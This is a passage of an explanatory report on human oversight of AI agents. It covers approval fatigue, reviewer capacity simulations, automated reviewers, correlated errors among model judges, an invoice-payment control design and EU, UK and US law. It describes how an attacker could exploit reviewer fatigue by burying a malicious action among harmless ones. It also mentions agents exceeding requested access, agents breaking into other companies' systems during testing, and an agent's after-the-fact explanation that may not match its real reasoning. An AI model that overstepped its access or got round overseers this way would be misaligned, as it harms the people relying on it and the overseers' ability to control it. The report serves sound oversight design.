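One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The flight simulator results suggest a stronger reply, which is that people adapt to reliable automation by paying less attention to it.

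Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because a tired user won't read them and an explanation can make a wrong action more convincing. They also reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that no one has demonstrated such models, and that developers who train on users' preferences depend on the judgement of the same tired people. This last argument is weaker than the others, since developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues mention that trend as a further sign that human feedback may not keep correcting AI.

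### People and AI as a team

Having a person approve an agent's actions is one way to combine people with AI, and researchers have tested many others. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did no better than whichever of them was better alone.

A reviewer can make an agent's results less accurate. In a hypothetical example, the invoice agent gets 950 of 1,000 invoices right. The clerk corrects 20 of the 50 mistakes but overrules 30 correct decisions, leaving 940 right. A reviewer improves accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as the agent improves because there are fewer errors to find.

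People can also fail to take good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Like the radiologists, the physicians had trouble telling when the AI was right, but they lost accuracy by not following it rather than by following it too often.

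These averages treat all errors alike, but some mistaken approvals do much more harm than others. If the clerk wrongly holds back a payment to the paper supplier, it takes a telephone call to sort out and the payment is a day late, whereas the company loses $4,180 if the clerk lets a forged invoice through. A person who makes the human-AI pair less accurate overall could therefore still be worth having for a few decisions where mistakes are expensive.

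Some evidence also suggests that people can get better at this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the pooled results and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. There was tentative evidence that teams did better in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the results.

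The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also improved. Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice alone might explain some of the improvement. Approval prompts provide almost no such feedback. A clerk who approves a payment to a fraudster may learn of the mistake weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money, and a programmer who refuses a harmless command will probably never learn that it was harmless.

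## What effective human oversight would require

A programmer answering an approval prompt gets no feedback, often cannot see what the command will do, and has other work waiting. Putting a person in the loop therefore adds little safety unless that person also has the means to recognise a bad action and stop it.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only under four conditions:

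- *Causal power.* Something the person can do would actually prevent the harm.
- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough to see the risk and to choose the right response.
- *Self-control.* The person is free to choose, fit to work and able to keep their attention on the task.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk.

In their account, the first three together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. A company can't reasonably blame a clerk for approving a fraudulent payment if the clerk couldn't have known it was fraudulent or couldn't have held it.

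Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they think it helps a person meet the conditions that are on it. An employer still has to make sure that the person is competent and has enough time. The table applies these requirements to the clerk's job.

| The clerk needs | Example of its absence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The prompt gives the supplier and the amount, but not the change of bank account | A forged invoice looks routine |
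| Time | 400 payments are waiting half an hour before the bank's deadline | The clerk approves them in bulk |
| Competence | The clerk has never handled invoices without the agent | The clerk sees the new account and thinks nothing of it |
| Authority to refuse | Only the head of finance can hold a payment, and she is on a flight | The clerk spots the fraud and the money goes out anyway |
| A motive | The clerk's bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly | Doubtful invoices get the benefit of the doubt |

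An overseer's authority can exist only on paper. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option". Authority can also be empty when an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control". A lack of real choice may also affect how people see their job. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash. These findings are about feelings, not performance, but people who feel uninvolved probably have less reason to look closely.

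The right motive is the easiest requirement to undermine by accident. Making overseers explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but if the clerk has to write a report only after refusing a payment, approving becomes the easier choice. Sterz and colleagues also warn against conflicting roles, such as having a hiring manager both find the best candidates and check the software's ranking of them for unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to rule out bad intentions, but could make good ones more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

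### Seeing the effects first

Giving reviewers better information can greatly change which actions they approve. *Shall We Approve?* describes an agent that proposes a standard command to delete old build files and recompile a program. In one project, the command deletes only those files. In another, a configuration file makes the same command delete the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

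The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there and gives the reviewer a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. On a benchmark in which ordinary-looking tools concealed the damage, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Giving the reviewer a prediction of the effects also reduced harm, but didn't reduce the number of harmless commands the reviewer blocked.

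The reviewer in these tests was a language model. A person would probably benefit from the same report, given time to read it. Restoring a snapshot undoes only what happened inside the sandbox, so it can't recall a payment from a fraudster's bank. This is why Caper cuts off outgoing network connections. The nearest equivalent for the invoice agent is to prepare each payment in the accounting system and show the clerk what would change before anything reaches the bank.

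### Attention as a budget

Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each makes 20 tool calls an hour, for a total of 1,000 actions. If people review 10% of them for two minutes each, every hour of agent activity requires 200 minutes of review, or more than three people working without a break. A single reviewer could spend 36 seconds on each of those 100 actions, or keep to two minutes and review only 3% of the total.

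Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens when a company ignores this limit. The simulation uses 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, from harmless ones to disguised deletion commands. Software scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who tires. If *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action at review number *n* is

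max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches all dangers up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is reviewed |
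|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, reviewing more actions makes the outcome worse beyond a certain point. An extra review helps only if it catches more danger than the reviewer later misses because of the added fatigue.

The reviewer was simulated, with no human participants, and Turan says the turning point follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, while in ordinary work hardly any are, so the percentages don't apply to a real company. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A reviewer who catches little when fresh has less accuracy to lose through fatigue, so sending too much to review could do less harm in practice.

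The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless requests. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the attack began to work.

A company also has to decide what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious one labeled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. If two clerks differ that much, one will hold payments that the other would approve, and the company can't measure how well either is doing until it settles on a standard.

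### When a review pays

A review is worth its cost when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the review

The earlier formula for the share of actions to review assumed that reviewers catch every error. Including the catch rate changes the answer considerably.

Suppose the invoice agent works for a larger company and makes 1,000 payments a day. Five are wrong, and each error loses $2,000, so the company loses $10,000 a day if nobody checks. Suppose clerks review every payment and catch errors at the 13.6% rate that Anthropic measured among its testers. They save 5 × 0.136 × $2,000 = $1,360 a day. At two minutes each, the reviews take about 33 hours. If an hour costs $30, the company spends about $1,000 a day to save $1,360.

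Now suppose the clerks review only the 50 riskiest payments, such as those to new bank accounts, and that these include three of the five errors. If they spend five minutes on each payment, they catch 80% of those three errors. That saves 3 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $4,800 a day for about four hours' work, which costs $125.

The improvement comes from the higher catch rate. At 13.6%, reviewing the same 50 payments would save only $816. Choosing a few payments helps because the company can then afford to have someone check them properly. The 80% catch rate is a guess, but any rate above 23% would save more than reviewing every payment did.

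The other 950 payments contain two errors. At a 13.6% catch rate, reviewing a payment saves an average of 57 cents, which is less than the $1 that the clerk's two minutes cost. Review can still be worthwhile when the possible loss is very large. If a payment has a one in 10,000 chance of losing $500,000, reviewing it saves an average of $6.80 even at this low catch rate.

The cost of a review should also include the trouble caused by wrongly holding good payments. The calculation also depends on knowing which payments are risky. The agent's confidence is a weak guide, as the Princeton tests found. Facts such as a changed account number are better, because a simple program can check them even when the agent has detected nothing. The company should also check a few random payments from the other 950 to see whether the risky group still contains most of the errors.

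### Who chooses the decision points

One way to save attention is to have users decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

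One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Users write rules |
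|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment doesn't show why they agreed so often. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control.

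Nothing real was at stake, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. The rule-writers did worse than both other groups, but the difference was statistically reliable only against the group that approved everything, not against the group with the model. The first group's 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The two tests used different actions, but Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, so the gap is some reason to think that people do better when prompts are few and clear.

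The invoice agent would be safer if the company, rather than each clerk, set its decision points. The company should use "never" rules wherever it can, because the 16 in Yan's study blocked 31 excessive actions without requiring the user's attention.

### Remedies for inattention

Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that oversight degrades the overseer, also propose remedies. They did not test any themselves, and some are new ideas. Several concern when people are asked to make decisions. For example, an agent could finish a batch of related work and present all the changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgement.

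Another remedy is to add friction by making approval deliberately harder. The clerk might have to enter the account number from the supplier's contract before seeing the one the agent proposes, or write down what evidence would change their mind. Friction has some of the most direct experimental support of these remedies. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such measures reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, especially among people who enjoy demanding thought. But people tended to like and trust a system less when it helped them perform better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise reports that stricter versions led to better decisions but were less pleasant to use. It also warns that too much interruption can make performance worse. These drawbacks are a good reason to use friction only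 for the 50 risky payments.

Companies can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using invented failures, outputs known to be bad and replays of near misses. When a company uses cases from its own history, people with plenty of time should first work out the right answers. The company can then compare those answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. Anthropic's experiment used planted errors, which shows that the method can measure attention. That doesn't mean it improves attention, although Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or retraining.

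It takes a long time to measure the clerk's catch rate precisely with planted errors. If the clerk gets one each working day and catches 16 of 20 in a month, the true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The company also has to make sure approving a planted payment doesn't send any money.

Employers could collect other signs of inattention, such as how long each review takes or how often the reviewer refuses. This is workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use the data to judge performance. A clerk who knows that the company times reviews can also game the measure by leaving each invoice open for two minutes while doing something else. Reporting results only for the whole team would protect individuals but make it harder to tell who needs a break.

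Training might help people to supervise well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, lessons in judging its output, and learning to notice one's own fatigue. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they see some in training, but note that the benefits of training are inconsistent. In Skitka's flight simulator, explaining two kinds of error beforehand reduced only one of them. Noticing one's own fatigue may be especially difficult. Dissanayake and colleagues studied how 12 people used AI in everyday life and found that participants could describe lapses in their oversight but often didn't recognise them at the time. Practice without AI also means spending hours working more slowly.

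Breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks don't depend on people noticing that they are tired. But they require more staff, and some knowledge of what the agent has been doing is lost each time the reviewer changes. The old experiment in which alternating levels of automation kept people alert offers some support for rotation, although the researchers changed the software rather than people's jobs.

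Finally, companies can assign oversight to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. This takes a second person's time, and that person may know the work less well. A programmer working alone can't do this, because they are both the agent's user and its only overseer.

It is hard to predict how much these remedies would achieve together over a year of real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight research consists of either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments.

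### What agent platforms already offer

Several platforms offer more than a yes-or-no approval. Operator, the browser agent OpenAI released in 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or hand control back so that a person can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the overseer approve, edit or reject each tool call. Editing is useful when a clerk finds a valid invoice with the wrong amount, because rejecting it would delay a payment the company owes.

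There are also more kinds of ways to stop agents now. A framework from IBM first slows an agent's tool calls, then cuts the agent off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, the software in the *Agents of Chaos* trial, recommends running the kill switch outside the agent, where the agent can't tamper with it. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group at once.

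Anthropic and Perplexity have told the US standards agency NIST that approval fatigue is a central weakness of relying on human approval, and Microsoft has argued for sending people only uncertain or high-impact actions. Singapore's general framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

Many in the industry also favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense for routine mistakes, which a company can count within weeks. It is much riskier for rare disasters, because in the earlier example it took about 300,000 invoices without a disaster to show that disasters were rare enough. An agent's record also depends partly on its current model, so a company should bring back some approvals when the vendor replaces that model.

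None of these features shows that oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much effort it takes and whether they manage to recover.

### Automated review, with people for the exceptions

A company could instead have a model review every action and send people only the cases it can't settle. Anthropic built Claude Code's automated reviewer in two layers. One scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other judges each proposed action before it runs. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer blocked it. The reviewer is also designed never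 to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

This arrangement largely removes the attention problem for routine actions. Its main weakness is that the agent and the reviewer are both language models and may misread a forged email in the same way. Adding more models helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had groups of models judge which of two answers was better, and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

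*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5.

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Suppose two automated reviewers each miss 8% of bad payments. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same bad payment 0.64% of the time. At 7.7 times that rate, both would miss it about 5% of the time, so the second reviewer would catch less than half of the bad payments the first one missed. Choosing between two answers is a different task from judging a payment, so the real overlap could be larger or smaller.

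Buying the second model from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap in errors between providers as within one. Both found more overlap among the more accurate models, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five weaker models to six strong ones roughly doubled the independent information, but a majority vote of the three strong models from different companies was still right slightly more often (93.3%) than a majority vote of the mixed group of eleven (91.5%).

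A check that uses no language model is a better safeguard against shared errors. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the account number on an invoice with the one on file, and no wording in the supplier's email will change the result. A phone call to the supplier provides a second source of information, as the radars did in 1980.

People who handle only exceptions face the problem Bainbridge described, because they get the hardest cases and little practice on ordinary ones. They also never see the bad actions that the automated reviewer allowed, so they can't learn where it fails. Giving them a random sample of approved actions to review would help with both problems. With that addition, automated review is sensible for routine and reversible actions. A person should still decide on payments to new accounts, where a mistake is expensive and hard to undo.

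### The invoice agent's oversight, assembled

The company with 1,000 payments a day can now combine these measures. The figures are again invented.

| Control | How the company sets it up |
|---|---|
| Spending limits | The bank rejects any payment by the agent above $10,000, and all of them once the day's total is 10% above normal |
| Approval of irreversible actions | A clerk must approve every first payment to a supplier, every payment to a changed account and every payment without a matching purchase order, about 50 a day in all |
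| Logs | The bank and the accounting system record each action where the agent cannot edit the record |
| Stop control | One switch, outside the agent, cuts off its access to the bank and email and holds every payment not yet sent |
| Reversal | Routine payments wait until 4 p.m., and staff can withdraw them before then; the accounting system keeps old versions of supplier records |
| Person in charge | The accounts manager, or a named deputy, can stop the agent without asking anyone |

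The bank enforces the spending limits, so they hold even if a forged email misleads the agent. The stop switch must halt the agent and also hold waiting payments, or the 4 p.m. batch would still go out. The manager tests the switch every month. The company doesn't judge the manager or the clerks by how many invoices they pay. It gives the manager this authority in writing, whether or not the law requires it.

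Software compares account numbers on all the invoices, and an automated reviewer checks the 950 routine payments. Two clerks take turns reviewing the other 50, along with ten random routine payments and one planted error. These 61 daily reviews take about five hours at five minutes each and cost about $150. The clerks spend the rest of the day on other work, which includes processing some invoices without the agent.

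If the clerks catch 80% of the three errors among the risky payments and the automated checks catch half of the two among the routine ones, the daily loss falls from $10,000 to $3,200. Most of the remaining loss comes from routine payments that look normal. Clerks would need 79 hours a day to spend five minutes reading each of those payments, so the company would probably do better to find out why the agent gets them wrong.

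The $4,180 invoice from the paper supplier arrives with a new account number. The software holds the payment because the number doesn't match, regardless of the agent's assessment. The clerk sees both account numbers, the email containing the invoice and the phone number from the supplier's original contract. The approval form stays locked until the clerk records whom they spoke to at the supplier. The supplier says its account hasn't changed, so the clerk refuses the payment, and the manager searches the log for other invoices from the same sender.

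## What the law says about decisions made by agents

No general rule in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a person to approve what an AI agent does, so the invoice company could legally drop most of the controls it has just set up. Companies mostly decide for themselves how much to delegate, but the law restricts particular kinds of decision, such as refusing someone a loan or a job. It also determines, though less completely, who pays when a decision goes wrong.

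### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight but no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, though it calls its thinking on them preliminary.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. In the first, the system is a product that needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one (Annex I). In the second, the system is intended for certain listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement (Annex III).

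Under EU law, an agent's risk category depends on its use, regardless of its design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one built in the same way to summarise meeting notes has only transparency duties. By the paper's analysis, an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders and triggers payment becomes high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

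A general-purpose agent can fall outside Article 14 because its provider, the company that develops it, doesn't intend it for any listed use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify such an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. The guidelines are not binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in mid-November.

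If a provider does exclude those uses, the legal duties can fall to its customers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company that creates an agent to sift CVs can itself become the provider in law. It must then assess the risks and write the technical documentation, which is difficult if it can't inspect the model inside the agent.

Having a person review an agent's decisions doesn't change its risk classification either. Under the European Commission's draft, a CV-screening agent stays high-risk even if a recruiter signs off every rejection. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system qualifies for a narrow exemption, for instance because it does purely preparatory work. A system that profiles people can't use that exemption. Dividing the job among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification, because regulators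 would assess them as a single system.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
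- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar

Nothing on this list requires approval before each action, so a human on the loop may be enough. The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

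The organisation using the system, called the deployer, must supply the overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what the clerk in the invoice example needs. "Support" could include time, but neither article mentions motive. A bank might therefore appoint a well-trained overseer and still pay a bonus for every file closed, which would reward speed rather than careful checking.

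The duty concerning automation bias is also modest. Skitka's flight simulator experiments suggest that an overseer who remains aware of the bias may still have it.

These oversight duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the law to 27 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

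Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. But a system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. An agent launched in November 2027 might therefore avoid Article 14 for years, or lose the exemption when its vendor replaces the underlying model. It is unclear whether courts will treat such a replacement as a significant design change.

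### A dispute over agents under test

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design agents so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since the same date, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that make general-purpose models.

The first major test of these powers concerns agents that no customer was using. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke into other companies' systems. Google disclosed a similar incident in September, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Act reaches in such cases.

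Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that it doesn't cover research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman replies that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Benifei also doubts that the AI Office, with about 125 staff, can enforce the rules properly.

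### When a human step is too slight to count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

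There are three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, and when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could easily try to avoid it by having someone click "confirm". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related arrangement involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a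 poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain how it had calculated the score, and the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know.

The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and it concerned two companies, not an agent and a clerk in the same office. But an organisation would have a weak defence if its clerk confirmed nearly every refusal without looking into it. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. As with Claude Code's approval prompts, the rate at which reviewers agree with the agent can't show whether they meet these requirements.

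In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. This could be a serious obstacle for a loan agent built on a language model. The model can always write a plausible reason for a refusal, but as with the Replit agent's confession, that reason may have had nothing to do with the decision.

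The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI amendments. White & Case reports that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, so Article 22 remains the law.

### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, an organisation generally no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions to make significant decisions by automated means. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

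The UK Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", a definition the EU leaves to guidance and case law. People can still disagree about what is meaningful. A British lender has less reason to pretend that a clerk decided, because it may openly let the agent decide. A person then gets involved only if the applicant objects, and an applicant who doesn't know that the agent misread a payslip may never object.

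### Guidance on agents

Most official documents written specifically about agents are not binding. The table sets some of them beside laws that are.

| Text | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of high-risk systems | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Law, applying since August 2026 |
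| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions about people | Law, applying since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same, with a more permissive rule | Law, applying since February 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Limits, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities | Voluntary |
| NIST's work on agents | Security, identity and technical standards | Voluntary and in progress |
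| UK Financial Conduct Authority's statement on agents | How existing financial rules apply | Guidance, backed by binding rules |

In its framework, published in January 2026, Singapore asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and access from the start and to name the people responsible for it. NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on agent standards the same year, but the agency doesn't police companies.

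Scientists have also recommended ways to manage agents' risks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The principles include human oversight, the ability to interrupt an agent, and giving an agent no more access than it needs.

Voluntary documents can still have legal effects. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may ask what good practice was at the time, and a business customer can write a framework into its contract. In the EU, a provider that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

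Guidance can also describe duties that already bind a company. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, holds firms and their senior managers responsible for complying with its rules, even when another company supplied the AI. Firms must show that they understand how autonomous a system is and can control its risks. A person doesn't have to approve everything. Pinsent Masons quotes a speech on financial regulation that called relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic".

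### Who answers for what an agent does

An AI agent can't own money or be sued, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form contracts even if no person reviewed what they did. A company whose agent orders 500 boxes of paper generally can't escape the contract by saying that nobody approved the order.

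The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI involves a chatbot that gave wrong advice. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after travelling, but the airline's policy didn't allow this and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

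The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website less than another. The small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action an agent might take itself, such as issuing the refund. But the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame an agent it had chosen to use with customers.

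Under a California law in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

Foreseeability is central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has ruled on that claim. The case could show how courts treat developers who openly admit that they can't fully predict their models. OpenAI could argue that nobody foresaw this particular attack. California could reply that a company that knows its agents are unpredictable should foresee that they might do something harmful, and contain them.

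Responsibility is less clear when several companies are involved. The New Indian Express quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, saying "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a provider sells a model that then hacks a website. The EU has dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, covers defective software. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property or lost data, so it wouldn't help a company whose invoice agent sent money to a fraudster.

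### Blaming the overseer

The person nearest to an accident may take the blame for a system they could barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

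In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Vasquez bore some blame, but Uber had given one person a monitoring task that research had long shown people do badly.

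A clerk who approves a forged invoice could be in the same position. A log entry reading "approved by clerk" would record who clicked, but not whether the prompt showed the changed account number. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support could help an employee argue that the employer failed first. It could also weaken the employee's case if the employer can produce a training certificate and a written job description.

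### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies from around the world and argued:

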